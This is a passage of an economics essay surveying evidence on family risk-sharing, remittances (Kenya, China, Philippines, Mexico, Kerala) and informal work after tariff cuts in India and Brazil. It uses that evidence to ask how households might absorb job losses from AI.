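Relatives in another region can help only if they can get money to the family cheaply. M-PESA, a service for sending money by text message, made this much easier in Kenya in 2007. A transfer cost 30 shillings, about 40 US cents, plus a small fee to withdraw the cash. Remittances travelled about 200 kilometres on average, and the bus fare to carry cash that far had been about $5.

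Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, interviewed 3,000 Kenyan households in 2008 and 2,282 of them again in 2009 or 2010. In the later interviews, 57 per cent of households reported at least one unexpected bad event in the previous six months, and 40 per cent reported an illness.

After such an event, consumption fell by about 7 per cent in households that didn't use M-PESA but did not fall significantly in those that did. The 7 per cent fall is only borderline statistically significant, but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger. Food consumption held up in both groups, so the households without M-PESA must have cut mostly non-food consumption.

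M-PESA users were already richer and better educated, so they might have coped better anyway. Jack and Suri therefore allowed for the effects of education, occupation, bank accounts and phone ownership on how well a household coped. They also looked at how close each household was to M-PESA's agents, the shopkeepers who exchange electronic money for cash, whose number grew about fourfold between the main survey rounds. Households with more agents within a kilometre or two protected their consumption better, whether or not they had signed up, so the result is less likely to reflect only the kind of people who adopt new services.

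Remittances explain at least part of the effect. A bad event raised the chance of receiving money by 13 percentage points more for users than for non-users. Users also received money from more people, and from a larger share of the relatives and friends with whom they had ever exchanged money. Jack and Suri estimate the extra money at about 1,000 shillings over six months, which they equate to 4 per cent of annual consumption. That looks too high, because average consumption was more than 60,000 shillings a person, which would put the share below 2 per cent. If so, remittances alone probably can't explain the whole effect.

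Cheap transfers would let more relatives afford to send a displaced worker money, but how much this helps depends on what those relatives do for a living. A drought in one district doesn't affect a cousin who works in an office 200 kilometres away, but his employer can adopt the same accounting software as the worker's employer in the same month.

### Losses that last and losses that everyone shares

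The Indian and Kenyan tests provide little evidence about shared losses because their calculations cancel out anything that lowered everybody's consumption equally. Townsend measured each household against its village's average, and Jack and Suri compared households in the same area at the same time. Most of the individual losses were also fairly small or short, such as a poor crop or an illness within the past six months.

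*Growing Apart* (Attanasio, Meghir and colleagues, 2022) examines losses closer to the kind AI might cause. It uses a survey of households in 149 Chinese villages from 1989 to 2009, when many people left farming and migrants grew from 20 to 31 per cent of the villages' workforce. It uses movements in income and food consumption over time to separate temporary income changes from lasting ones, and changes in one household from those common to its village. The table gives the share of each type of income change that passed through to consumption, so zero means complete protection.

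| Kind of income change | 1989–1997 | 1998–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, one household | 0% | 4% |
| Temporary, whole village | 0% | 0% |
| Lasting, one household | 4% | 12% |
| Lasting, whole village | 2% | 62% |

In the early period, households had nearly complete protection from all four. By the 2000s, a lasting 10 per cent fall in a village's income cut consumption by 6.2 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, and the fall in consumption could plausibly be anywhere from under a fifth of the income loss to all of it, but the change from the earlier period is statistically significant. The estimates for temporary village-wide changes are too uncertain to be very informative.

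Lasting losses confined to one household look well covered. Only 12 per cent of such a loss passed through to consumption, against 62 per cent when the whole village suffered, and Attanasio and colleagues infer that fellow villagers absorbed about half of it. The theory of limited commitment would suggest less help for someone who may never be able to repay. But these losses were moderate. Attanasio and colleagues estimate that a typical lasting change moved a household's income by about 18 per cent, whereas a clerk who takes up day labour loses more than 60 per cent of his earnings.

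Differences between provinces may help explain why protection weakened. After 1998, a household's food consumption followed its own income more closely in provinces where fewer villagers farmed, more migrated, and fewer villages had collectively owned enterprises. This fits Munshi and Rosenzweig's argument that people with opportunities elsewhere are less dependable members of a network. The evidence is only suggestive, since provinces differ in many other ways, and the link with migration loses its statistical significance when all three factors are included in the same regression.

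None of these factors did much to explain the larger failure to cover village-wide losses, which Attanasio and colleagues link to changes in government support. Agricultural collectives had once spread risk across several villages, and higher levels of government stepped in after big losses. A 1994 tax reform moved revenue to the central government but left local governments with most of their responsibilities, and the transfers meant to fill the gap became less responsive to local hardship.

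Much of the protection Chinese villagers had in the early 1990s came from public institutions. Private gifts averaged less than 3 per cent of household income. When a household's income fell by 100 yuan, net private transfers to it rose by only about 2 yuan.

### When insurance, credit or cash arrives

If families can't cover a lasting, shared loss, formal help has to cover more of it. Field experiments suggest that whether formal help drives out family help depends on what kind it is and who gets it.

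Cash transfers in rural Mexico added to what villagers had to share. *Indirect Effects of an Aid Program* (2009), by Manuela Angelucci and Giacomo De Giorgi, examines Progresa, a programme that paid poor households and began in randomly chosen villages. Consumption also rose among neighbours who were not poor enough to qualify. They received more gifts and loans, and they drew down their savings, presumably because they felt safer. Villagers thus passed on some of the public money, whereas the usual fear is that public aid will displace private help.

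In India, however, formal credit weakened social ties. Banerjee, Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, in *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets* (2021), mapped who lent to, advised and visited whom in 75 villages in Karnataka. A microfinance lender, which makes small loans to poor households, then entered 43 of them. The number of social ties fell more in those villages, even between households unlikely to borrow from the lender. The lender had chosen the villages, so the comparison could mislead, but a randomised trial in Hyderabad gave similar results. Households unlikely to take the new loans lost the most informal borrowing. One explanation is that people with a formal lender spend less time keeping up with neighbours, which leaves everyone else with fewer chances to form ties.

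Munshi and Rosenzweig found a similar risk in simulations. When wealthier rural households had better access to credit, more of them sent migrants to the city and left the caste network. This hurts poorer members in two ways, according to *Why is labor mobility in India so low?*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the published research. The smaller network smooths consumption less well, and it redistributes less to keep its remaining wealthy members from leaving. In the model, the relative consumption of the poorest fifth falls from 0.75 to 0.48, where 0.31 would mean no redistribution.

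A simulated safety net for the poor, similar to India's rural employment guarantee, increased migration in every income group it reached. Migration also rose among the richest households, who got nothing from it directly, because their informal support network was worth less to them once poorer members began to leave.

Insurance against shared losses can complement family help. Mushfiq Mobarak and Mark Rosenzweig, in *Selling Formal Insurance to the Informally Insured* (2012), offered rainfall insurance to randomly selected members of Indian sub-castes. The policy paid according to a rain gauge, so a farmer some distance from the gauge could lose his crop and get nothing. Castes that already covered members' individual losses could compensate such a farmer, which made the policy more attractive. Demand was lower only where the caste already covered shared rainfall losses too.

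By the same logic, a public benefit that paid out when a whole occupation lost work could support displaced clerks and leave relatives to cover the isolated losses they handle well. This extrapolates from farming, where the rain usually returns the following year, whereas the clerks' jobs may not return.

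## Remittances when the migrants' own jobs are hit

Economists have studied how remittances change when the family at home loses income and when the migrant does, mainly in the Philippines and Mexico.

### A bad harvest at home

Ordinary survey data don't easily show whether migrants send more when their families are in trouble. A family might work less because it gets money from abroad, or send a daughter abroad because its farm is failing. Either way, low income at home would coincide with high remittances, even if the migrant was not responding to a loss.

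Yang and Choi (2007), in *Are Remittances Insurance?*, avoided this problem by studying only the changes in income that followed unusual rainfall. Bad weather in the Philippines can ruin a harvest there without affecting a nurse's salary in Riyadh. Remittances replaced roughly 60 per cent of the income households lost. Yang and Choi detected no effect of these losses on consumption in households with a migrant, whereas consumption in other households responded strongly. They could have missed a small effect, but migrants clearly provided a lot of protection.

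Few families have that protection. In the national survey behind Yang's *International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment* (2008), only 6 per cent of Philippine households had a member working overseas in mid-1997. *Remittances, Informal Loans, and Assets as Risk-Coping Mechanisms* also uses rainfall to study income losses, but among farm households in the rural Philippines. These households insured only about 16 per cent of their consumption, with little sign of effective help from family and friends. The most likely reason for the difference is that most farm households have nobody earning abroad.

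### When the shock reaches the migrant

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 came close to an experiment on migrants' incomes, because few people had foreseen it and migrants had already chosen their destinations. Filipinos were working in at least 58 countries. In about a year, the US dollar and the main Gulf currencies gained 50 per cent against the Philippine peso and the Taiwanese dollar gained 26 per cent, while the Malaysian and South Korean currencies lost 1 and 4 per cent. A family with a worker in Saudi Arabia therefore got a windfall that a family with a worker in Malaysia did not.

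From July 1997 to October 1998, Yang followed 1,646 families with members abroad and compared how their circumstances changed. Families with migrants in different countries differed in education and income, but the results barely changed when he allowed for these differences. For the outcomes he could check, families that later had larger gains were not already doing better in the year before the crisis.

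When a migrant's currency rose by 10 per cent against the peso, the family received 6 per cent more in pesos. At that rate, a worker in Saudi Arabia, where the riyal gained 52 per cent, would have sent about 31 per cent more pesos but 14 per cent fewer riyals. Migrants passed on much of the gain but apparently kept or saved some of it. Their families spent the extra money mainly on children's schooling and small businesses, and child labour fell. Yang's *Remittances and Poverty in Migrants' Home Areas*, which uses the same currency changes, finds that poverty also fell in families whose migrants gained.

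*Abundance from Abroad* (Khanna, Murathanoglu and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains lasted, by comparing Philippine provinces according to where their migrants worked in 1997. The initial gains in migrant income grew about six-fold over time, and three-quarters of the long-run increase came from income earned inside the Philippines. Better education accounted for about a fifth of it.

But these were nearly all gains, and a job loss may not have an equal and opposite effect. Among the twenty main destinations, only Malaysia and South Korea had falling currencies, and they employed fewer than 6 per cent of the migrants in Yang's sample. A change in the exchange rate also doesn't alter a migrant's wages or rent in the host country, whereas a pay cut leaves less money to cover the same rent.

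Suppose the clerk's cousin in Dubai earns the equivalent of ₹80,000 a month, needs ₹60,000 to live on and sends the remaining ₹20,000 to relatives, including ₹5,000 to the clerk. If the dirham gains 25 per cent against the rupee, the same remittance is worth ₹25,000. If his employer instead cuts his pay by 25 per cent, to ₹60,000, he has nothing left to send unless he spends less on himself. Because a migrant has to pay for food and rent first, remittances can fall by a much larger percentage than wages.

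The Philippine economy shrank by 0.8 per cent in 1998, and urban unemployment rose from 9.5 to 10.8 per cent. The weak peso made wages earned in dollars and riyals worth more just as jobs at home became scarcer. If AI hurt India's economy more than the economies where its migrants work, a falling rupee could help Indian families in the same way, provided their migrants were still earning.

The country's migrants worked in dozens of countries, but this did little to protect any one family. About 90 per cent of the families in Yang's sample had just one member abroad, so their remittances depended on one person's job in one country.

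### When the jobs abroad disappear

The best evidence on actual job losses comes from Mexico. *The International Transmission of Local Economic Shocks Through Migrant Networks* (Caballero, Cadena and Kovak, 2023) uses data on where in the United States migrants from each Mexican community had gone. The Great Recession of the late 2000s destroyed far more jobs in some American labour markets than in others, so the paper compares Mexican communities with strong ties to the worst-hit places with communities whose migrants had mostly gone elsewhere.

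In the communities tied to the worst-hit places, more migrants came home, fewer people left and remittances fell. These communities also lost the chance to replace that money by sending someone else abroad, and they had more people looking for work. Local employment and hours worked rose significantly, while wages did not change.

Returning migrants and their relatives could find work without driving down pay, which is somewhat reassuring. But higher employment does not mean that people were better off, because families also take on extra work when they can no longer count on money from abroad. Caballero and colleagues also found that spending on durable goods and children's education grew more slowly, roughly the reverse of what happened in the Philippines.

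The comparison leaves out any loss that affected all of Mexico equally. It also covers a recession, after which many American employers would hire again.

Many migrants who lose their jobs cannot stay abroad to look for another. In Yang's sample, 96 per cent of migrants were temporary workers, whose contracts typically required them to go home when the work ended. Their families then have another adult to support without the remittances.

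### Kerala and the return from the Gulf

Kerala, a state in south-west India, has long sent workers to the Gulf. During the pandemic, many contract workers left the Gulf for India. Kerala's share of India's remittances fell from 19.0 per cent in 2016–17 to 10.2 per cent in 2020–21, then rose to 19.7 per cent in 2023–24, according to the bank surveys in Gajbhiye, Kundu and colleagues' *Changing Dynamics of India's Remittances* (2025), an article in the Reserve Bank of India's bulletin. India's total fell by only 3.6 per cent in 2020–21, so remittances to a single state can fall much more than the national total.

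Kerala may have lost less than the fall in its share suggests. Over the same surveys, Maharashtra's share jumped from 16.7 to 35.2 per cent, then fell back to 20.5. Migration alone could hardly cause such a large swing, so some of it probably reflects how banks recorded the money's destination.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Headwinds of COVID-19 and India's Inward Remittances* (2022) linked the Gulf's falling share of India's remittances to slower migration and to Indian migrants working in informal sectors. A family that depends on such migrants may still be relying on informal work.

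Kerala's remittances recovered from about $8 billion in 2020–21 to about $23 billion in 2023–24, estimated by applying the state's share to the national totals. The Gulf's building sites and hotels presumably still needed workers once the pandemic eased. Many of the migrants who had come home could realistically plan to go back, which they could not have done if technology had taken over their jobs.

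These totals don't show how the returnees' families lived in the meantime, including whether they borrowed, sold property or took their children out of school. The Kerala Migration Survey, a household survey that Gajbhiye and colleagues cite, found that students made up a considerably larger share of the state's emigrants in 2023, and that more of them were choosing countries outside the Gulf. Students often need money from home before they can send any back, so more emigration doesn't necessarily mean more protection for families.

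### Why distance is not enough

Remittances protect a family only while the migrant's income moves independently of the family's. Suppose a clerk and his migrant cousin each have a 10 per cent chance of being out of work in any year. If the two risks are unrelated, the cousin will be earning in nine out of ten years when the clerk needs help.

If they both have the same chance p of being out of work, and the correlation between the two events is r, the chance that the cousin is out of work when the clerk is out of work is:

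p + r(1 − p)

With p at 10 per cent, the chance that the cousin is out of work when the clerk needs him is 28 per cent if r is 0.2 and 55 per cent if r is 0.5. His overall risk of losing his job is the same in both cases.

Because employers everywhere can buy AI, whether migrants lose income at the same time as their relatives at home depends less on distance than on occupation. For an accounts clerk in Pune, a cousin who lays bricks in Dubai is good protection. A cousin who keeps accounts in New Jersey may not be, even if he can send money cheaply, because he could lose his job when the clerk does.

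### Where India's money now comes from

A growing share of India's remittances comes from rich countries, where many Indian migrants do professional work. The table shows each source's percentage share in the Reserve Bank's surveys of banks, as reported by Gajbhiye and colleagues.

| Source | 2016–17 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.9 | 27.7 |
| United Kingdom | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Singapore | 5.5 | 6.6 |
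| Canada | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 26.9 | 19.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Gulf states except Qatar | 46.7 | 33.8 |

The four rich countries at the top of the table and Australia together supplied just over half of India's remittances in 2023–24. The six Gulf states supplied 38 per cent, although about half of all Indian migrants live there. Policy Circle's *Remittances growth cushion India's external account* reports that the Gulf's share fell from 47 to 38 per cent, but the earlier figure seems to leave out Qatar. If Qatar is excluded from both years, the share fell by 13 percentage points instead of 9.

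The surveys don't record senders' occupations, so these have to be inferred from other data on migrants. In the United States, 78 per cent of Indian migrants work in management, business, science and arts occupations. In the Emirates, most Indians do manual work, especially in construction, and others work in healthcare, hotels and tourism. If Indians in management and professional jobs in the United States sent money in proportion to their numbers, they would supply more than a fifth of India's remittances. That group includes surgeons as well as programmers, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the money AI could threaten.

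The shift protects India better against a slump or war in the Gulf, but probably less well against AI, because more of the money now comes from people whose work resembles that of salaried employees in Indian cities.

### What the 2026 figures show

The 2026 conflict in West Asia threatened remittances from the Gulf, but India's remittances surged that spring. Policy Circle suggests that workers sent money early as a precaution and to take advantage of a weak rupee.

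The surge had largely faded by the summer. India received $39.3 billion in personal transfers in July–September 2026, up 3 per cent from $38.2 billion a year earlier, according to IANS's *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter* (2026). In the same quarter of 2025, the total had grown by 11 per cent, from $34.4 billion, according to NewsDrum's figures. Growth may have slowed partly because some money arrived earlier in the year.

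In April, Poonam Gupta, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, expected no fall in remittances from the region and thought demand for migrant workers might even rise if the conflict ended soon. The bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, warned that month that weak global growth could reduce remittances. Jain (2026), in *Remittance slowdown unlikely despite West Asia conflict*, also quoted Gaura Sen Gupta, chief economist at IDFC First Bank, who said that migrants might send money home as a precaution or return themselves.

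Migrants who fear for their jobs may send their savings home before they return themselves, so remittances could rise shortly before they fall. A quarter of rising remittances is therefore weak evidence that migrants' jobs are safe.

The headline totals also include more than wages. Of the $151.7 billion in private transfers that India received in 2025–26, Policy Circle counts $110.5 billion as workers' remittances. The rest includes gifts and withdrawals from bank accounts that Indians abroad keep in India. A laid-off engineer could draw on such an account to support his parents for months, and the national total wouldn't fall until the savings ran out. The quarterly totals don't separate senders by visa or occupation, so the early effects of layoffs or tighter visa rules on Indian professionals could easily go unnoticed.

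### How much more migrants could send

Migrants who keep their jobs might send more money home than they do now. *Debt relief and remittances can offset foreign aid cuts for most countries* (Vismara, Prieto-Curiel and Hayward, 2026) gives some indication of how much more. It examines whether extra remittances could replace the $25.9 billion in foreign aid that it estimates 130 countries lost when governments cut aid sharply in 2025.

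They first calculated what each country would receive if all its working-age migrants sent home 18 per cent of average income in the country where they live. A country's spare capacity is the gap between this maximum and what it receives now. Using a tenth of it would make up for the lost aid in more than half of the affected countries. The Philippines would need only 1 per cent, but Kenya would need 68 per cent. In 16 countries, all African, even the full amount would be too little. Many of their migrants live in neighbouring countries where wages are low, and a large share already send money home.

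India lost close to $1 billion in aid. Replacing it would take 3.25 per cent of the country's spare remittance capacity, which implies that this capacity totals about $30 billion a year. At ₹90 to the dollar, that would cover the average male salary for about 9 million people, or roughly 6 per cent of India's salaried workers. No real response would reach this ceiling, because every working-age Indian abroad who sends nothing would have to start sending money every month.

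It also assumes that migrants' incomes hold up. The World Bank put India's remittances at $129 billion in 2024, so the maximum would be around $160 billion. If job losses abroad cut that maximum by a fifth, it would fall to about what India already received, and migrants would have no spare capacity to send more.

Even a large increase in remittances would go mainly to the senders' relatives, who are often not the people in greatest need. In Yang's Philippine sample, 51 per cent of the families with a member abroad were in the richest quarter of the population, partly because of the remittances themselves, and only 7 per cent were in the poorest quarter.

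## What tariff cuts did to workers in India and Brazil

A family with no migrant to call on has to earn more at home, and for most Indians that means informal work. The early 1990s are a better guide than ordinary years to whether informal work could take in many displaced people at once, because in ordinary years jobs disappear a few at a time. India and Brazil both cut their tariffs steeply in the early 1990s, and whole industries lost much of their protection from imports within a few years.

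### How to measure a region's exposure

Most studies of these reforms measure a region's exposure as the average tariff cut across industries, weighted by each industry's share of local jobs before the reform.

Suppose a country cuts its tariff on garments by 30 percentage points and its tariff on crops by 2. In a mill town, 60 per cent of workers make garments and 40 per cent farm, so the town's exposure is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 2, or 18.8 points. In a farm town, where 10 per cent make garments and the rest farm, it is 4.8 points. Ten years later, the share of workers in informal jobs has risen by 9 points in the mill town and by 2 in the farm town. The mill town's exposure was 14 points higher and its informal share rose by 7 points more, so each extra point of exposure goes with an extra half-point rise in the informal share. Two towns could differ by chance, but a regression across hundreds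 of regions can estimate this slope and allow for other differences between them.

Like the comparison of Mexican communities, this method cannot measure the national effect. If informality had risen by 4 points in the mill town and fallen by 3 in the farm town, the gap would still be 7 points and the estimate would be the same, but the national change in informality would be quite different.

Researchers also have to decide how to count jobs that imports don't threaten directly, such as teaching or cutting hair. The main Indian study includes them with a tariff cut of zero, while the Brazilian studies leave them out. If half the mill town's workers had such jobs and the other half were split between garments and farming as before, the town's exposure would be 9.4 points by the Indian method but still 18.8 by the Brazilian one. A "10-point larger tariff cut" therefore means different things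 in the Indian and Brazilian research, and the estimates are not directly comparable.

The comparison is fair only if governments did not choose industries that were already declining for the largest tariff cuts. Brazil's government unexpectedly abolished its import bans in March 1990, then brought tariffs closer together over five years, so the industries with the highest tariffs got the largest cuts. The pattern of high tariffs dated from 1957, so the cuts probably did not reflect how each industry was doing in 1990.

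### Poverty in rural India after 1991

Topalova (2010), in *Factor Immobility and Regional Impacts of Trade Liberalization*, compared India's rural districts before and after the country opened to trade in 1991. Poverty fell more slowly and consumption grew more slowly in districts whose industries lost more protection. These effects were strongest among the least mobile people at the bottom of the income distribution, and in states whose labour laws made it hard for workers and capital to change industries.

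A district whose average tariff fell by 10 percentage points more than another's ended up with a poverty rate about 4.7 percentage points higher, and average consumption about 7 per cent lower, than would otherwise be expected. India was also opening industries to foreign investors and abolishing industrial licences at the time. When Topalova controlled for those reforms and for the spread of bank branches, the poverty estimate fell only slightly, to 4.2 points.

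These estimates are imprecise, and the 4.7 points could plausibly be anything from roughly zero to more than 9. The effect on poverty has the same sign in every version of the calculation, but the effect on consumption is small or statistically insignificant until the comparison allows for how districts differed before the reform. A check for the same pattern in data from before 1991 is too imprecise to show whether exposed areas were already falling behind, but the poverty estimate remains significant, at 5.8 points, when Topalova allows for earlier trends.

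Other economists have disputed the result. Hasan, Mitra and Ural (2007) called an earlier version of Topalova's work the most sophisticated evidence on the subject, but when they compared Indian states, they did not find that poverty fell more slowly in the more exposed ones. *Trade liberalization and poverty reduction: new evidence from Indian states* repeated the comparison with a 2004–05 survey, which avoided the much-disputed poverty figures for 1999–2000, and again found no sign that exposure slowed the fall in poverty. Where the relationship was statistically significant, poverty fell faster in the more exposed states and regions.

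An error in the disputed survey would cancel out of Topalova's comparison if it affected every district alike, so the dispute is a weaker objection than it seems. The size of the areas compared probably matters more. A single state can contain both a struggling weaving district and a thriving port, so its average may improve while the weavers fall behind. The later survey also gave exposed places five more years to recover. The district results are more relevant to informal safety nets, because growth at the other end of the state does little to help a weaver's neighbours. But they are imprecise and other findings contradict them, so they are at most moderate evidence of local harm.

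Researchers also disagree about why poorer places gained less from trade. In *Trade, Poverty, and the Lagging Regions of South Asia*, Krishna, Mitra and Sundaram blame weak links to world markets, since changes in international prices reached India's lagging states less fully. On their account, the main cause was too little trade rather than import competition. A review published by the labour-research institute IZA notes that poverty in India fell dramatically as trade grew. This is compatible with Topalova's finding, since exposed districts could become less poor and still fall behind the others.

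The two sides do agree that labour law mattered. Topalova found the most harm in states with inflexible rules, and the state-level studies found the most benefit in states with flexible ones. In both accounts, the effect of tariff cuts depended on how easily people could move into other work.

### Two decades in Brazil

Brazil's average tariff fell from 30.5 to 12.8 per cent between 1990 and 1995. Tariffs fell little in farming and mining but by more than 30 points in clothing and rubber. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, traced the effects until 2010. They express most of their results as the effect of a 10-point larger tariff cut, roughly the gap between regions near the top and bottom of the range of exposure.

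Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used two kinds of records. Employers' reports to the labour ministry follow formal workers from year to year. A formal worker in Brazil has a work card signed by the employer, which brings rights such as unemployment insurance, severance pay and paid holidays. People disappear from the employers' reports when they leave formal employment. To find out what happened next, the researchers used the census, which covers everybody, including the self-employed, but does not follow individuals.

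The table shows how regions with a 10-point larger cut had changed by each census, compared with less exposed regions.

| Outcome | By 2000 | By 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people without work | up 3.0 points | no clear difference |
| Working-age people in informal work | up slightly less than 3 points | up 5.3 points |
| Earnings of informal workers | down about 4% | no clear difference |

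Informal work eventually took in the people who would otherwise have been jobless, but slowly. The extra joblessness was still there in 2000, five years after the tariff cuts ended, and had gone by 2010. Many families must have supported somebody for years in the meantime. In the first decade, informal work grew mostly among employees without a signed work card. By 2010 the growth was mostly in self-employment, which suggests that people turned to working for themselves when nobody would hire them.

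It is reasonable to infer that the people without work in 2000 were the ones doing informal work in 2010, though the census cannot prove it. The working-age population of hard-hit regions did not shrink, and the pattern was similar when Dix-Carneiro and Kovak looked only at people born in the same years. They also cite research in which unemployed Brazilians moved into informal jobs four to five times as often as into formal ones.

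Some earlier studies of the same reform found no effect on informality. Several covered only manufacturing and tested whether informality rose most in the industries with the largest cuts, so they missed people who left manufacturing. Another followed individual workers for a year at a time and found that tariff cuts put more of them out of work but did not move more into informal jobs. That fits the slow pattern in the census, since a year is too short to see workers give up on formal employment.

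### The earnings that did not come back

Formal workers' losses kept growing. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak followed about 585,000 people aged 25 to 44 who had formal jobs in industries open to trade at the end of 1989. Over the next 21 years, workers from a region where the tariff cut was 10 points larger spent 9.9 fewer months in formal work, compared with an average of 125. They also lost formal earnings worth 1.8 times their annual pay before the reform. Ten months without formal work, at their old pay, would explain less than half of that loss, so a large part of it probably came from lower pay in the formal jobs they still had.

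In 2010 they were still behind by about 16 per cent of their old pay. This figure overstates their total loss because it leaves out any informal earnings. But when Dix-Carneiro and Kovak combined formal and informal workers, average earnings in hard-hit regions were still substantially lower in 2010, by about as much as in 2000.

In *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* (2015), Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that the effects on formal wages and employment grew for 20 years. Economists had expected the gaps between regions to close as people left for better labour markets. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak think capital was the main reason the effects grew. Owners could not move factories quickly, but they invested elsewhere as machines wore out, and each departure made the region less productive for the firms that remained. If AI displaced workers in the same way, losses in the first few years would understate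 the final loss.

Few people in either country left the hard-hit regions. Caste networks may have kept some Indians at home, but they can't be the whole explanation, since Brazilians stayed too.

The tariff cuts also hurt workers whose industries did not compete with imports. Formal workers who started in shops, transport and other untraded businesses lost 5.7 months of formal work, a little over half the loss of workers in traded industries. Many of them would normally have moved into factory jobs that no longer existed, and they presumably also had poorer customers. This weakens the family network as insurance, because when a town's main employer shrinks, a brother in a different trade has worse prospects too.

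Competition from the newcomers may also have hurt informal workers for a while, as their earnings had fallen 4 per cent by 2000. Those earnings later recovered even though more people were doing informal work by then, which is somewhat puzzling. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggest that poorer customers switched to the cheaper goods that informal businesses make, but they had no regional spending data to test this.

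### Where labour inspectors seldom came

Brazil's labour law was expensive to obey, and it was easier for employers to ignore in some places than in others. Inspectors drove out from local labour offices, so firms far from an office were less likely to be visited. In *Enforcement of Labour Regulation and the Labour Market Effects of Trade*, Ponczek and Ulyssea (2021) used this distance to compare places with strong and weak enforcement between 1991 and 2000. They telephoned all 121 offices to ask when each had opened, and counted only the 92 that existed before the tariff cuts.

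After a tariff cut of about 10 percentage points, informality among low-skilled employees rose by 3 points in places close to a labor inspection office, and the share of low-skilled people without work rose by 3.9 points. In remote places, informality rose by 10 points and the share without work hardly changed. Employers apparently cut jobs where they could not evade the law, and kept people on without a signed work card where they could. More formal businesses also survived in the remote places, which makes sense because registered firms employ many of Brazil's informal workers.

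Labour offices were not placed at random. A remote area might have less productive firms or worse public services, which could affect how it responds to imports. Ponczek and Ulyssea controlled for distance to the state capital, local government spending, inequality and earlier rates of informality. The effect on informality remained, but the effect on joblessness became weaker and only marginally significant. Informality and joblessness moved in opposite directions, which supports their explanation, since general underdevelopment would more naturally make both worse.

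The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ulyssea and Ponczek used the number of inspections per firm instead of distance alone, they found that informality rose by 12.1 points under weak enforcement, with no loss of work for low-skilled people. Under strict enforcement, informality did not rise, but the share of people without work rose by 10.3 points. In an earlier version of the study, *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and the Labor Market Effects of Trade* (2018), they estimated the rise in informality at only 4.6 points and the rise in people without work at only 6.5.

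Their figures for informality also do not measure jobs saved. Some people who worked without a card would otherwise have had no job, but others would have kept a formal one. Formal employment fell further where enforcement was weak, so both happened. The next table gives a rough calculation of the balance between the two. It applies the 2021 distance-based estimates to 1,000 low-skilled adults who start with the average pattern of work in 1991.

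| Change after a tariff cut of about 10 points | Strong enforcement | Weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| People in formal jobs | −35 | −75 |
| Informal employees and self-employed | −4 | +75 |
| People in work | −39 | about 0 |

On these figures, weak enforcement keeps 39 more people in work but leads to the loss of 40 more formal jobs. About half of the extra informal workers would otherwise have been jobless, and the other half would have had better jobs in the formal sector. The split is approximate because remote regions had fewer formal jobs to lose.

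Whether that trade-off leaves workers better off as a group depends on what informal work pays. If an informal job pays w times as much as a formal one, 39 people gain w and 40 people lose 1 − w, so the group gains only if w is more than about 0.5. In India, men's average earnings from self-employment are above that threshold, at about three-quarters of salaried pay, but twenty days of casual labour a month pays less than 40 per cent. This calculation also leaves out sick pay, severance pay and the other benefits of a signed card, which a family would miss most the next time something went wrong.

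Most jobs in India are informal, which makes it similar to the parts of Brazil that labor inspectors seldom reached. Its displaced workers would therefore probably move into poor jobs rather than become unemployed.

### More jobs, but less to share

In *Trade and Domestic Distortions*, Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) use a model to study how informality affects a whole economy, which regional comparisons cannot show. In the model, firms choose whether to obey the law, and small, unproductive firms can avoid it most easily. The researchers confirm that informality limits the rise in unemployment when demand for labour falls, but find that it can worsen the loss of real income.

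An invented example shows how both can be true. One more worker would add 150 to the value of a factory's output, but taxes and regulations would cost the factory 50, so it will pay at most 100. In an unregistered workshop, the same worker would add only 110, but the owner pays no tax and can offer 105. The worker takes the workshop job and earns slightly more, while the economy produces 40 less than it could have. If a downturn pushes more people from factories into workshops, most of them still have work, but the country has less total income and less tax revenue for public help.

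Closing the workshops could do more harm than good. *Trade and informality in the presence of labor market frictions and regulations* (2021) uses an earlier version of the model that the same economists fitted to Brazilian data. In that version, suppressing informality raised productivity but reduced employment and overall welfare, since some of the people who lost workshop jobs did not find factory ones. The paper describes the informal sector as a buffer against unemployment in a bad economic shock, but not against the loss of welfare.

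In Brazil, too, informal work seems to have kept people earning something, but it did not restore what they had earned before, and it did little for relatives who depended on a formal salary. A government that cracked down on informal work during a wave of displacement would probably put more people out of work altogether, as Dix-Carneiro and Kovak also warn.

The model compares the economy before a change with the economy after it has fully adjusted, so it is less informative about the years in between, when families need help most. The harm from misallocation depends on factories having productive jobs to offer. If AI permanently removed many of those jobs, employing people in workshops would reduce the economy's total output by less, though the workshops would not pay any better.

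### Would informal work protect graduates?

In Brazil, the effects fell mostly on people with little schooling. Ponczek and Ulyssea estimate that among those who had not finished high school, a tariff cut of about 10 points raised informality by 5.2 points and the share without work by 2.7. Among those who had finished, informality and wages did not change significantly, and the share without work rose by 1.2 points, which is only marginally significant. This was the case even though, in the average region, the better educated were about twice as exposed to imports as less educated workers.

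Ponczek and Ulyssea's high-skilled group includes everyone with a high-school diploma, not just university graduates, so bank cashiers and surgeons are counted together. The group made up about 12 per cent of people in the average region in 1991.

Educated workers may not have escaped these effects. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that workers at all levels of education lost formal employment and moved into joblessness and informal work to a similar extent. The two studies measure exposure differently for educated workers, and Ponczek and Ulyssea leave the self-employed out of their main measure of informality, which may explain some of the disagreement. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak also found that informal earnings later recovered only among less educated workers.

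If educated workers did fare better after the tariff cuts, the most likely reason is that their skills were useful in other industries. A bookkeeper who lost her job when cheap imports closed a garment factory could look for the same work at a supermarket or a hospital. AI that keeps accounts can do that work for all three employers. Brazil's experience is therefore weak evidence that graduates would escape a shock that devalued their skills across industries.

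There is also little sign that educated Brazilians could fall back on informal work. They fared about the same whether enforcement was strong or weak, whereas weak enforcement kept low-skilled people in work. One reason may be that employers run more risk when they hire skilled staff off the books, as Ulyssea's earlier research on Brazilian firms suggests. Another may be that few educated workers needed informal work, in which case the effects of the tariff cuts don't show whether they could have found it.

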